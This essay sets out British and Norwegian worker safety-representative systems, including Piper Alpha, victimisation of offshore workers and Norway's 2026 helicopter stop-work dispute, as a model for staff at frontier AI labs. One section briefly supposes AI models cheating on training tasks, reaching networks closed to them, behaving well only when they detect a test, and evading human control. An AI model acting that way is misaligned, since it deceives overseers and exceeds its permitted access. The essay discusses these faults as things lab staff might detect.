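# Worker participation and safety representatives as a model for AI lab employees

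## What worker participation in safety means in hazardous industries

Worker participation in safety means giving employees a formal role in controlling the dangers of their workplace. Most industrial countries require employers to inform and consult workers about hazards, and some also give workers the power to inspect the site, investigate accidents or halt a job. British coal miners gained a legal right to appoint their own inspectors in 1872. Participation matters most under a major-hazard regime, the special safety law for sites where one failure can kill many people, such as offshore platforms, refineries and chemical plants. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to ask for a say over the risks of their own work, and hazardous industries have a long record of what worker participation can and cannot achieve.

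### Four forms of participation

When a technician at a chemical plant finds that a pressure-relief valve has missed its yearly test, four different things might happen. Discussions of "worker voice" often fail to distinguish them.

The technician might go to a safety representative, a worker whom colleagues elect or a union appoints, with legal powers to inspect, investigate and be consulted. In Britain, *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* allow the representative to investigate the valve, raise it with the employer, inspect the workplace every three months after written notice, and copy the safety documents that the employer must keep by law. The employer must give representatives paid time off for this work and consult them "in good time" about, among other things, the safety consequences of new technologies. If two representatives ask in writing, the employer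 must set up a safety committee within three months, where management and representatives review safety together. These functions do not add to the representative's own legal duties. The employer may withhold information whose release would seriously damage the business for reasons unconnected with safety, and may still disagree with representatives after consulting them.

The technician could instead walk away from the unit under the right to refuse, or shut it down under stop-work authority, which halts the operation for everyone. British law protects workers from punishment for leaving a place of danger if they reasonably believe the danger is serious and imminent and they could not reasonably be expected to avert it. It also protects "appropriate steps" to shield themselves or others. A 2021 order amending the Employment Rights Act 1996 extended these protections from employees to the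 broader legal category of workers. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, included a version of stop-work authority in its *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993), which binds only the states that ratify it. Under Article 20, workers at a major-hazard site may interrupt an activity, within the scope of their job, when their training and experience give them reasonable grounds to believe that a major accident is imminent. They must tell a supervisor or raise the alarm before they act or as soon as possible afterwards. Imminence is a demanding test that a valve a month overdue would probably fail, as would most of the slow deterioration that comes before a disaster.

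At a third level, union officials might try to change how often every plant in the country tests its valves. They would do this through a tripartite body, a standing forum in which employers, unions and the regulator all have seats. Britain's Health and Safety Commission, which dated from the 1970s, worked in this way. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Myers, 2022), it had three seats for employers, three for employees, and a nominee for local government. Senior officials of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the inspecting agency, brought policy papers to its fortnightly meetings. The law barred the Commission from individual enforcement decisions, so it could help rewrite the rule on valve testing but could not decide how to enforce it at a particular plant. Ministers merged the two organisations in April 2008, and the commissioners became non-executive directors with less of a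 policy role.

Finally, the technician might report the missed test to someone with the power to act on it. The law forbids retaliation for such a report if it qualifies as a protected disclosure. According to a UK government factsheet, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a past, present or likely future failure of a listed kind, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, damage to the environment or a danger to someone's health and safety. The disclosure must usually go to the employer, a legal adviser or an official body that the law names for the purpose. HSE is one such body, but it does not enforce the law against retaliation, according to its guidance *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*. A whistleblower can act without being elected, belonging to a union or having the agreement of colleagues, but gains no right to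 inspect the plant or take part in decisions about it.

Worker participation in safety is different from pay bargaining. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Worker Participation in Health and Safety Matters* separates four degrees of influence: information, where management tells representatives what it plans; consultation, where they can comment and expect reasons if management disagrees; negotiation, which ends in a binding contract; and co-determination, which gives workers a veto. Pay bargaining is negotiation, whereas most safety law stops at consultation. A seat on the company board is even less like safety representation. An employee director votes on strategy, budgets and executive appointments for the whole firm, and may never hear about a faulty valve. A safety representative can inspect the valve but has no vote on those decisions.

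In practice, safety and bargaining have been less separate. The 1977 regulations let only recognised unions appoint representatives, meaning unions that the employer accepted as bargaining for a defined group of staff. Parliament had originally allowed for elections by all employees, but it repealed that subsection in 1975. Most British workplaces without a recognised union had no equivalent regulations until 1996, though offshore platforms got their own rules after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

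### The Robens report and the 1974 Act

The reasoning behind the British system comes largely from a committee that the government appointed in 1970 under Lord Robens. At the time, about 1,000 people a year died at work in Britain and half a million were injured. In *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the committee concluded that the country had too much safety law of the wrong kind. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules covered different workplaces, and seven inspectorates in England enforced them alongside local authorities. Much of the detail was obsolete, including regulations from 1921 on a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more.

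The committee thought more rules would not have helped much. Factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966 and counted 270 reportable accidents. They could attribute only 50 to clear breaches of regulations. Most of the others had to do with working habits, untidy sites and human error. The state could not solve the problem through inspection either, because there were hundreds of thousands of workplaces to visit. The committee's greater concern was that extensive rules led people to regard safety as somebody else's job. It concluded that primary responsibility had to lie with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

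Employers create the risk, so they must manage it as they manage production or sales, with a named director in charge. Workers must help, and the committee held that they would accept their share of responsibility only if they could take a full part in making and monitoring safety arrangements. It considered safety representatives more important than safety committees, because a representative with a right to inspect could be useful even where management was reluctant. But it did not propose making either compulsory. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, wanted a legal obligation. The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' body, replied that no law could compel the two sides to cooperate. The committee settled on a general duty to consult workers, and admitted that this would be hard to enforce. It also accepted that nobody had a credible way to measure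 how consultation affected day-to-day safety.

Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, every employer must ensure the health and safety of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and must consult safety representatives where they exist. The Act gave ministers the power to create those representatives, and the 1977 regulations followed. Employees must also take reasonable care of themselves and others, and cooperate with the employer's safety measures. Myers, a former Health and Safety Executive official, notes that people often misread this as making workers and managers equally responsible, but the prime duty stays with the employer. In a major-hazard regime, the equivalent of the employer is the duty holder, the company legally responsible for controlling the hazard. It often has to submit a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that its operation is acceptably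 safe.

Section 3 of the Act also gives employers a duty towards people outside the workforce whom the business might endanger, such as neighbours. Employers must consult employees' representatives about employees' safety, but they have no equivalent duty to consult for people outside the workforce, who have no such representatives.

### Why workers should have a role

The most familiar argument for worker participation is that workers see things managers do not. The Robens committee wrote of workers' close acquaintance with habits and attitudes on the shop floor, and Stein (2026) gives the example of staff knowing which exit door sticks. Stein also reports that workers had noted 31 near misses before the 2010 disaster at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and that the employer had addressed none of them. The argument assumes that there are warning signs before harm occurs, that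 the people closest to the work can recognise them, and that management would not otherwise learn of them. Workers at Anacortes did spot the signs, but nobody had to respond, which is a reason to give representatives powers as well as a way to make suggestions.

A second argument is that it is only fair for workers to have a say in the dangers they face. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists among its principles a right to be involved in decisions that affect one's working life, especially one's health. This argument holds even if workers know nothing that managers don't. But it depends on the workers and the people at risk being roughly the same group. Nearly everyone at risk on an offshore platform works there. A chemical works beside a town also endangers residents, and a serious failure at an AI lab might mostly harm people who have never worked there.

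The third argument is that workers can act as a check when production pressure rises. The Robens committee warned that good intentions in the boardroom achieve nothing if managers nearer the shop floor think only about output. An inspector might visit once a year, but a representative is there on the day the schedule slips. This check works only if representatives have less to gain from the schedule than managers do and can object without losing their jobs. The law can give some protection to those who object. HSE's *Employment protection* guidance warns employers that they may face a tribunal if they penalise workers for raising reasonable concerns about harm. But a statute can do little about what representatives gain from the schedule, because that depends on how they earn their living.

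This last argument conflicts somewhat with the Robens committee's belief that employers and workers had a natural identity of interest in safety, which left "no legitimate scope for 'bargaining'" about it. If that were wholly true, there would be little need for a check. The ILO Encyclopaedia, however, favours rights strong enough for representatives to function independently of management, and reports evidence that they sometimes achieve more than joint committees because they depend less on goodwill. It seems safer not to rely on goodwill when a plant is running behind schedule, even if it is enough on an ordinary day.

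### Process safety and everyday injury

Most of the accidents that the Robens committee studied were falls, knocks and mishaps in handling materials. An everyday injury like these usually hurts one person, has an obvious cause, and happens often enough for a company to count. Process safety is the prevention of explosions, fires and toxic releases, which are rare but can kill dozens of people. These accidents tend to need several failures at once, such as a corroded pipe, an alarm that operators have learned to ignore, and a valve that nobody tested. Each failure may go unnoticed for years because the other safeguards still work.

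Companies can improve personal safety without improving process safety. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 170, even though BP's injury figures had been improving. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, investigated the company's safety culture. Its central finding, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal, was that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The injury counts were accurate, but they did not measure process safety.

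The distinction also limits how far the Robens reasoning applies. Most building-site accidents involved no breach of regulations, which is a fair argument for relying on habits and local knowledge. That argument hardly applies to a reactor vessel, where the danger may be invisible from the shop floor and even one mistake is unacceptable. A representative who deals with process safety needs technical training and access to test records and near-miss reports, as well as the ability to spot visible hazards such as a loose handrail.

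### Who would see a problem first in a frontier lab

Frontier lab employees mostly work at desks, and the serious hazards of their work are far more like those that process safety deals with than like everyday injuries. Pretraining teams run long computations on thousands of chips, in which a model learns from text and other data. Post-training researchers then use rewards and examples to shape its behavior and teach it to carry out tasks. Evaluation staff and "red teams", who attack the model on purpose, test it for dangerous abilities and deception. Other researchers study its internal workings or try to make its training more reliable. Infrastructure and security engineers keep the computers running and control access to them. After release, another group watches for misuse. Executives decide what to train and when to release it.

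Who notices first depends on the fault. If a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, the post-training researchers who read its transcripts are likely to find out first. If it reaches a network that should be closed to it, security engineers will probably be the first to see signs of this in the logs they monitor. Evaluations would reveal an ability to help with weapons, or a user would discover it if the evaluators missed it. Lawyers, sales staff and many of the product engineers would not know about any of these faults until a colleague told them.

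A refinery operator can sometimes hear a pump failing or smell a leak, but even the researchers closest to a model rely on test scores, charts and samples from far more text than anyone could read. Those scores may look fine if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. A lab might also record fewer wrong answers every month without learning whether its model would evade human control, much as BP learned nothing about the risk of explosions from its injury rate.

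## Elected safety representatives on British offshore platforms

The British sector of the North Sea is a useful first case because the government introduced safety representatives for a workforce that mostly had no recognised union to appoint them. Most AI lab employees have no recognised union either. The offshore system has been in force since 1989, so it has a long record to examine.

### From Piper Alpha to the Cullen report

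On 6 July 1988, Occidental's Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea blew up and 167 people died. Woolfson (1993), in *Five years later, they are still in peril on the sea*, called it the world's worst offshore disaster. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. He criticised Occidental's attitude to major hazards as superficial and found gross deficiencies in its permit-to-work system, which was supposed to keep central control over dangerous jobs. Occidental had already faced prosecution after an earlier death on the same platform.

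Workers on Piper Alpha had no legal right to safety representatives. The 1977 regulations that let unions appoint them onshore had never applied offshore, where the Department of Energy was responsible both for safety and for getting the oil out quickly. A government review in 1980 recommended a safety committee on every installation. In 1981 a minister told the House of Commons that the government had agreed in principle to extend the onshore system offshore (Hansard, *North Sea safety*), but this led to no change. *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"* (Whyte, Tombs and Smith, 1995) reports that the department, the unions and the operators' association met three times in almost eight years and could not agree on what role unions should have. Some companies set up voluntary committees, but Woolfson describes these as largely ineffectual, with management controlling the agenda.

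Days after the disaster, the department announced that it would introduce a new system within a year. The department avoided the dispute over unions by having the whole workforce elect the representatives. When the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, laid the regulations before Parliament in June 1989, he stressed that they would cover every offshore worker, including contractors' employees (Hansard, 1989). The regulations came into force that September, more than a year before Cullen reported.

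Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. The main ones required each operator to submit a safety case and moved regulation from the Department of Energy to HSE. Three concerned the workforce directly. Recommendation 27 was that the regulator, operators and contractors should support workers' involvement in safety, with front-line supervisors involving their teams every day. Recommendation 30 was to give safety representatives legal protection against victimisation, and recommendation 31 was that operators should pay for their training.

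Cullen was more cautious about unions. He said that industrial relations lay outside his remit, but accepted that union appointment could make representatives more effective, mainly through the "credibility and resistance to pressures" that union backing would bring. He still did not recommend the onshore system of union appointment. In a Commons debate in March 1991, Parkinson's successor, John Wakeham, attributed this to the small number of union members offshore, the limited recognition of unions and the complicated pattern of employment (Hansard, 1991). Union appointment would have left a large part of the workforce without representatives. Lord Wedderburn, an opposition peer, read the same paragraphs differently, arguing in the House of Lords the following year that Cullen had held back only because the government was already reviewing the 1989 rules. That review kept elections, so more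 workers had a representative, but the representatives had less support when they disagreed with management.

### How workers elect a representative

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* apply to installations that normally have people on board. The installation manager, who is in charge of the platform, first divides the workforce into constituencies by area of the platform, type of work, employer or some other objective criterion. There must be at least two constituencies, each with between 3 and 40 members. The workforce includes contractors' staff and the self-employed, but excludes the manager. Visitors staying no longer than 48 hours do not need to be assigned to a constituency.

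Each constituency may elect one representative. A candidate must belong to the constituency and needs two other members to nominate and second them. The manager must give candidates reasonable facilities to campaign, and must hold a secret ballot if more than one person stands. A sole candidate takes the post without a vote. Workers who think a ballot was unfair can complain to the government, which can order another. If nobody stands, the manager must record the vacancy in the installation's logbook and keep an up-to-date list of the constituency's members on display.

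A new election is due after two years. The post ends sooner if the representative resigns, loses their job or is away from the platform for twelve weeks in a row. An employer can therefore remove a representative from office by dismissing them or moving them elsewhere for that long.

### What a representative can do

Under Regulation 16, representatives may investigate hazards, accidents and complaints from their constituents, and raise these or more general safety matters with the manager and the employers on board. They sit on the safety committee, consult their constituents and speak for them when government inspectors visit. They may also act for workers whose own representative is absent. As under the 1977 rules, none of these functions imposes a legal duty, so a representative who checks a compressor and misses a fault cannot be held responsible for it under the Regulations. Workers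 would have good reason not to stand for election if they could be prosecuted for missing a fault.

Regulation 17 gives representatives the same right as their onshore counterparts to inspect every three months after written notice, and they can inspect more often if management agrees. After a serious accident, they can inspect the area involved and anything else they need to see to work out the cause, provided that it is safe and their constituents' interests might be involved. They may take advice from anyone, on the platform or elsewhere, so a representative without a recognised union can still telephone a union.

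The representatives' strongest power concerns immediate danger. Suppose two representatives believe that a crew is about to open a pipe that still contains gas under pressure, and that this poses an imminent risk of serious personal injury. They take the matter to the installation manager, who must send a written report to a government inspector as soon as is reasonably practicable. A representative may also write to the inspector directly, by the fastest practicable means. Unlike their Norwegian counterparts, however, the representatives cannot order the crew to stop, so the job goes ahead unless the manager, the inspector or the crew halts it.

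The rule at least stops the manager from keeping the disagreement on the platform. British mineworkers have a weaker version. Under *The Mines Regulations 2014*, two representatives may report an imminent risk underground to the mine operator and copy the report to HSE, but this rule does not require the operator to write to anyone.

Some offshore companies let workers stop a job as a matter of policy. HSE's *Play your part!*, a booklet for offshore workers, describes a crew who were pressure-testing equipment while other contractors' staff kept crossing their safety barriers. The operator failed to prevent this, so the crew stopped testing until they were assured that people would respect the barriers. Their own managers and the operator then backed them. The crew acted because they trusted their employer to support them, which is less secure than having a legal power to stop work.

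### Access to the safety case

Representatives can see and copy any safety document that the law requires the platform to keep, except individuals' health records. A separate rule, regulation 18A, covers the safety case and dates from the safety case regulations of 1992. It entitles representatives to a written summary of the safety case's main features, including any remedial work and its deadline. They can also read the full document and get copies of the parts they need for their functions.

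The companies on board must also provide any other information that representatives need, with exceptions for matters such as national security, legal proceedings and, as onshore, serious commercial harm. The commercial exception does not appear in regulation 18A, so an operator cannot use it to refuse to show a representative the safety case.

Operators must consult representatives when preparing a safety case. Since 2005, they have also had to consult them when revising or reviewing it, and to summarise in the safety case how they did so.

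### The committee, paid time and training

Once a platform has an elected representative, its owner must set up a safety committee. The installation manager chairs it, and management may appoint one other person. All the representatives are members, and the committee can add others by unanimous vote. It must first meet within six weeks and then at least every three months. It reviews safety measures, accidents, representatives' training and constituency boundaries. It sends its minutes to the owner, who must keep them onshore for years.

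Representatives usually outnumber management on the committee, but their majority gives them limited power because the committee can only make recommendations, mostly to the manager who chairs it. It also cannot hold a valid meeting without the chair.

Representatives get paid time off for their functions and training, as onshore representatives do. The 1989 text made the representative's employer responsible for training, but the duty holder, often a different company, is now responsible. Any company that breaches its obligations under the Regulations commits a criminal offence unless it can prove that it took all due care and did not consent to the breach.

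### What the inspectors found

In 2010 HSE spent six months checking whether companies were following these rules. It carried out 41 inspections covering 25 duty holders, according to *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011), a report in the British safety magazine SHP. Inspectors found satisfactory compliance on 23 installations, although they gave verbal advice on 16 of them. After the other 18 inspections, HSE sent formal letters to request improvements. It did not test whether platforms with active representatives had fewer accidents.

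Of the 41 installations, 35 generally complied with the requirements for safety committees. Consultation was much weaker. In 13 instances representatives felt that management informed them of decisions rather than consulting them, and in another 10 they said that consultation took place but could be better. If each instance was a different installation, representatives on more than half of the installations had some complaint about consultation. Committees may have done better because a quarterly meeting is easy to arrange and leaves minutes for an inspector to read, whereas real consultation means asking workers before managers decide.

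The head of HSE's offshore division called the results encouraging, but Jake Molloy, an organiser for the RMT union, thought they showed an industry "fundamentally failing to involve workers", and pointed out that companies had had 22 years to get consultation right. Molloy's colleagues had elected him as a safety representative in February 1990, and he served for almost seven years, according to a biography from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. An expert panel that reviewed British offshore regulation after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 drew on the same inspections. It concluded that the industry would benefit more from safety representatives if the representatives were better trained, SHP also reported.

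HSE's *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*, an enforcement circular for its inspectors last updated in July 2024, acknowledges that companies have not always consulted effectively on changes to safety cases. HSE also notes that crews have become smaller and rely more on contractors than when the government drafted the rules, which makes parts of the rules hard to apply. A contractor with only a few people on board may have nobody to cover for a representative who leaves to inspect a deck or attend a meeting. HSE asks inspectors to take into account duty holders' efforts to comply with the spirit of the rules. It also reports that most representatives train during their time off onshore, under payment arrangements with their employers, although the law entitles them to train during working time.

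Whyte and colleagues interviewed a small group of offshore workers in the 1990s, who described poor consultation over safety cases. On one platform, a company executive held an hour-long meeting in the cinema about the safety case. He spent half of it explaining the process and then asked for questions. The workers had not seen the document, and nobody asked anything. Elsewhere, managers gave representatives a copy and between an hour and half a day to read selected sections, and told them that this was their only chance to comment. Workers at another meeting wanted the lifeboats moved, but were told that the safety case was already final.

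More time would not have been enough. Several interviewees doubted that they could have contributed properly to a safety case without the backing of an organisation, and Woolfson argued that workers lacked the skills and technical language to audit one. The right to read a long engineering document is worth much less to a representative without an independent expert to consult.

### "Not required back"

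The most serious criticism of the system is that workers were too frightened to use it. Offshore workers spend a few weeks at a time on a platform and then go home. If a manager marks someone "not required back", or NRB, that person may learn on reaching shore that there will be no next trip. Woolfson wrote that before Piper Alpha, companies had often done this to workers who raised safety issues. Contractors' staff were especially exposed. One operator's employee told Whyte and colleagues that people employed directly, like him, usually got three warnings, while contract workers often got none.

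In the 1991 debate, the Labour MP Chris Mullin said that contract workers lived in a "climate of fear" and that some faced long unemployment for having raised safety concerns. Wakeham replied that the government would not tolerate victimisation and that anyone with evidence should produce it. To do that, workers would have had to identify themselves as complainants, which they were afraid to do.

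All the workers whom Whyte and colleagues interviewed agreed that fear of reprisal kept representatives from raising certain issues in committee, usually the more important ones, which might interrupt production. A former representative said that management would quickly fix a welder's unearthed equipment and take credit for it, but that if he had demanded that a major job follow the regulations on hazardous substances, the company would have refused and he would not have been back. Another representative objected when he saw a crew lifting heavy equipment with winches meant only for carrying people. The installation manager, who was also in charge of the job, told him to "stick it or quit". The representative asked for a transfer, and two days later learned that he was not required back.

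Interviewees divided representatives into "tame" ones, who raised minor matters and sometimes saw the post as a way to keep their jobs, and a minority of "strong" ones. Elections did little to favour the strong ones. Whyte and colleagues cite earlier research that found ballots were rare because most candidates stood unopposed and managers had to persuade people to come forward. On some platforms the representatives were foremen and supervisors. Two known trade unionists said that management had kept them from standing.

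This was a pilot study, and Whyte and colleagues say their sample was too small to be representative. They also favour a larger role for unions. But the pattern they describe is worrying, especially for process safety. If workers feel able to mention a loose cable but not a shortcut in a major operation, a committee can resolve dozens of complaints a year without discussing the hazards that could destroy the platform. Its records would look good, as BP's injury figures did before Texas City.

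In one successful case from the interviews, drillers asked their representative to tell the installation manager that they could not work safely after two weeks on board, and the manager exempted them from a new three-week shift pattern. Malcolm Spaven and Chris Wright, who studied the offshore system, found that representatives tended to reject a role for unions in it.

### The 1992 Act and its successors

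Parliament responded to the fear of victimisation with the *Offshore Safety (Protection Against Victimisation) Act 1992*, which carried out Cullen's recommendation 30. Baroness Turner, an opposition peer, introduced the bill, and the government rewrote it with her agreement. The Act made it unfair to dismiss an offshore employee for carrying out, or proposing to carry out, the functions of a safety representative or committee member. It also covered penalties short of dismissal and attempts to deter someone from the role.

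These were fairly strong protections by the standards of British employment law. Ministers told the Lords (Hansard, 1992) that representatives could bring a claim however briefly they had worked for the employer, and could receive higher compensation than in an ordinary dismissal case. They could also seek interim relief, an order that can keep someone in their job or on their pay until the hearing. But the government removed a clause that would have protected any individual worker who approached the safety inspectorate. It reasoned that such a worker could go to a representative instead, but this was little help to workers whose representative was unwilling to challenge management.

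The Act also left self-employed contractors unprotected because it covered only employees, although the 1989 Regulations allow these contractors to vote and stand for election. Contractors' staff faced a practical difficulty, because a claim for unfair dismissal is made against the employer, but the person who decided that a contract worker should not return might be an installation manager from another company.

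The offshore Act was in force for less than eighteen months. Brightmine's *Victimisation on health and safety grounds* explains that Parliament passed wider legislation in 1993, implementing a European directive, to protect employees in every industry against dismissal on health and safety grounds. The offshore Act was repealed with effect from 30 August 1993. The minister had predicted the repeal during the debate, so it did not signal that the government was abandoning the policy.

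There is little evidence of how much difference the Act made. When an MP asked about its implementation in June 1992, the minister said only that people who believed their rights had been infringed could complain to an industrial tribunal. Woolfson accepted that legal protection had improved, but thought that victimisation was hard to prove and that "a determined employer will always find a way". Whyte and colleagues published their interviews three years after the Act. Most of the workers they interviewed were still afraid to take safety concerns to their managers, although some of the dismissals they described may have happened before the Act. One worker said that the law helps only after a representative has lost the job. A tribunal might award money much later, but colleagues would already have seen what happened to the last person who complained.

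The industry later tried to regulate NRB decisions. Its trade body, Oil & Gas UK, agreed guidelines with the unions under which managers must give clear reasons for removing a contractor's employee from an installation. In Energy Voice's *Offshore staff will be encouraged to blow whistle over safety fears*, a Unite union official said the guidelines could be the "biggest thing since Cullen" for offshore safety. They address a weakness in the law, because a worker who is given no reason for being removed will find it hard to prove that safety complaints were the cause.

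Opinions of the system are divided. Steve Rae, who was on Piper Alpha the night it exploded, has recommended elected representatives to others in the industry, and Energy Voice credits them with helping to bring workers' safety concerns to managers. But thirty years after the disaster, industry and union officials told Upstream, a trade newspaper, that the system was failing the people it was meant to protect.

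Unions still complain that companies do not always follow the guidelines on removal, according to *OEUK's guidelines forthcoming changes to employment law put spotlight on NRB decisions*, a note by the Scottish law firm Burness Paull. The guidelines now call for written reasons and a proper investigation, but an installation manager can still remove anyone who presents a risk to "safety or good order". The firm expects more challenges to NRB decisions because the Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts the time an employee must work before claiming ordinary unfair dismissal from two years to six months. The shorter period should help workers who suspect they lost their jobs for raising a safety concern but cannot prove it, because an employer defending an ordinary claim must show a fair reason for the dismissal.

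## Norway's right to halt dangerous work and its three-party forums

Norwegian safety representatives have had the power to halt dangerous work since the 1970s. Safety representatives on a British platform can make the manager report an imminent danger to an inspector, but they cannot stop the job. In July 2026, Norwegian representatives used their power to stop two oil companies from flying workers offshore in a new type of helicopter. The regulator lifted the halt about a week later, and its written explanations to both companies show in some detail how the power works when an employer objects.

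### Who may halt work, and on what test

The power to halt dangerous work comes from Norway's Working Environment Act (in full, the *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc*), which the labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, publishes in English. The Act covers offshore petroleum as well as most employers on land. Employees must elect a safety representative at every workplace, although workplaces with fewer than five employees may agree in writing to do without one. Larger employers generally have one for each department or shift team, and a chief safety representative who coordinates the others. The employer pays for the representatives' training, which they may take on union courses, and must make sure they lose no income by holding the post.

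Under Section 6-3, a safety representative may stop work if they consider that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nobody can avert the danger by other means. They may stop the work only as far as they think necessary, and must tell the employer why without delay. If the employer disagrees, the halt lasts until the inspectorate decides whether work can continue. Offshore, Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, makes this decision.

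A further rule for the petroleum industry, Havtil's *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work*, sets out how a safety representative can halt work on the spot. If a crew were about to open a pressurised gas pipe, the representative would tell the person in charge to halt the operation. That person might offer an alternative, such as draining the pipe first. If the representative does not accept it, work must stop immediately.

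The representative is not liable for any loss the company suffers because of a halt under section 6-3. Without this immunity, few workers would dare to use the power, since even a short stoppage on a large platform can cost more than they could repay. But the immunity covers only halts under that section, so a representative who stopped work for another purpose might not have it.

Ordinary employees have a related duty under Section 2-3 to interrupt work if they consider that it cannot continue without danger to life or health. The danger need not be immediate, but the duty is closer to a right to refuse than to stop-work authority.

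Section 6-3 also covers only threats to the life and health of employees, which matters in any industry whose accidents can harm people beyond the site. A representative at a chemical works could not use it to protect the neighbouring town unless the workers were in danger too.

### Slower routes

The Act also covers less urgent dangers. Employers must consult representatives when planning anything that significantly affects the working environment, and must inform them of accidents, near misses and the results of health measurements. A representative who learns of a hazard and cannot remove it must raise it with the employer, who must reply. If nothing happens within a reasonable time, the representative goes to the inspectorate or to the working environment committee, which is Norway's form of safety committee.

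Any employer with at least 30 employees must have such a committee. Management and employees have equal numbers of votes and take turns to provide the chair, who has the casting vote. The outcome may therefore depend on whose turn it is to chair when the two sides vote as blocs. Unlike a British offshore committee, the committee can order the employer to measure a suspected hazard or take specific steps to protect life or health, and can set a deadline. An employer who is unable to comply must refer the matter to the inspectorate.

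Both slower routes came into play in the helicopter case before anyone halted a flight.

### The helicopters and the complaints

Norwegian platforms had come to depend on one helicopter type, the Sikorsky S-92, which was short of spare parts, and oil companies wanted a second. Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, began using two Leonardo AW189s in autumn 2025, and the smaller producer Vår Energi also used them. Vadla (2026) reported in *Blir syke av offshore-pendling*, for the broadcaster NRK, that the AW189 made about a tenth of each company's offshore trips. It served the Snorre A, Snorre B, Visund and Gjøa installations.

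The problem was cabin noise, which measured 94 to 101 decibels, compared with 90 in the older helicopters, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nye Equinor-helikoptre stanses på grunn av støy* (2026). The decibel scale is logarithmic, so 101 decibels represents about twelve times as much sound energy as 90. The noise also contained high frequencies and pure tones (sound concentrated at a single pitch). Equinor had identified the problem by November 2025 and modified the helicopters several times, but passengers kept reporting tinnitus, headaches and changes in their hearing.

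The employees' side tried the committees first. Equinor's offshore working environment committee debated and voted on the helicopters on 4 May 2026, according to *Havtil varsler pålegg etter støyutfordringer i AW189-helikoptre* (2026), a statement from Styrke, the main union involved. Styrke's leader at Equinor, Per Steinar Stamnes, thought the company should have grounded them that day. At Vår Energi, the representatives said that management had refused a vote at an extraordinary committee meeting by invoking its right to direct the business. Havtil then met Equinor and its representatives four times between 27 May and 17 June.

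Odd Karsten Andersen, a chief safety representative who had worked offshore since 1990, was one of the people who fell ill. He flew to Snorre B on 27 May and heard a noise he compared to an old washing machine spinning at an insane speed. When he came home two weeks later, doctors found hearing damage in both ears, and he was still on sick leave in late July.

### The halt of 6 July

Technicians finished another set of modifications in early July, and the companies planned to resume AW189 flights on Monday 6 July. The chief safety representatives at both companies halted passenger flights that day. Equinor's representatives pointed to a large number of reports and to seven colleagues they knew were on sick leave. By then Equinor had registered 169 cases of noise trouble, 129 of them involving tinnitus. An older model, the AW139, replaced the AW189, so workers could still travel.

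Both companies asked Havtil to lift the halt. Equinor argued that its new measurements showed a clear improvement and that exposure was well within the legal limits if passengers wore two layers of hearing protection correctly. Vår Energi relied mainly on its opt-out scheme, which let anyone decline the AW189 by sending an email.

The representatives at Vår Energi replied on 9 July that the companies assumed workers would use earplugs and headsets perfectly, but people had become ill while wearing the required equipment. They thought the precautionary principle should be decisive because the cause was still under investigation and technical work was unfinished. They also objected that an opt-out leaves each worker to judge whether they dare to take the risk.

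They had weakened their own position when they announced the halt by writing that Vår Energi's existing arrangement was sound and that they were acting "in solidarity" with colleagues at other companies. Three days later they withdrew both statements and said the halt was based on conditions affecting Vår Energi's own workers.

### Havtil's legal test

In its decision on Equinor, Havtil distinguished between starting a halt and keeping it in force. Under the Act, the representative can start a halt based only on their own judgement that there is immediate danger, even if the danger does not objectively exist. Once the employer disputes the halt, Havtil must decide for itself whether the situation is objectively dangerous.

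This second test is strict. Havtil told Vår Energi that the power is for acute situations in which a halt is necessary to prevent loss of life or serious health consequences and no other measure would avert the danger. Responding to the remark about solidarity, it added that representatives may halt work only if they actually believe that life or health is in danger, and that section 6-3 does not authorise sympathy action or other protests.

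Havtil accepted much of what the representatives said. It noted that Equinor had concentrated on reducing cabin noise without trying to explain the cases of tinnitus, and that the latest modifications had brought only a limited further reduction. It also agreed that letting people opt out did not reduce the noise. But it gave weight to the modifications already made, the double hearing protection, and a new test of whether each passenger's earplugs fitted. It gave the most weight to the fact that nobody had to fly in the AW189.

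In the Vår Energi case, Havtil concluded that there was no immediate danger to life and health, because the immediate danger could be averted in another way. This wording is awkward because it appears to both deny and assume the danger. In effect, Havtil did not need to decide how dangerous the flights were. Once it was satisfied that worried workers could travel by other means, the second condition in section 6-3 was not met and the halt had to end.

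The Act probably supports this reading, because a halt is an emergency measure and milder ones take priority where they work. Still, an opt-out protects only the people who use it, and it suits a noisy helicopter far better than most of the dangers a major-hazard regime is meant to control. An employer should find it harder to use the same reasoning against a halt over process safety, because workers can decline a particular flight but cannot opt out of the risk of an explosion while they are on the platform.

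The choice may also not have been entirely free. An Equinor worker who wanted another helicopter had to phone a call centre and then talk to the company's safety staff. Anyone still worried was offered a conversation with a company doctor. Equinor said it wanted to give people the facts so that they could make an informed choice, and Havtil considered this process a low threshold. Jarle Dregelid, a union representative, told the news agency NTB that individuals would find it hard to say no (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Equinor får bruke bråkete helikopter*, 2026). Contractors' staff had the same right, but to use it they would have to call their employer's customer.

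### How long the halt lasted

*Verneombudene stoppet AW189* (Stangeland, 2026) reported on 13 July that Havtil had lifted the halt, a week after it began. During that week, Havtil asked Equinor for more detail about its measurements and about tinnitus, and received the answers on 9 July. Havtil already knew the dispute well from the meetings in May and June, so a halt over an unfamiliar problem might take longer to decide.

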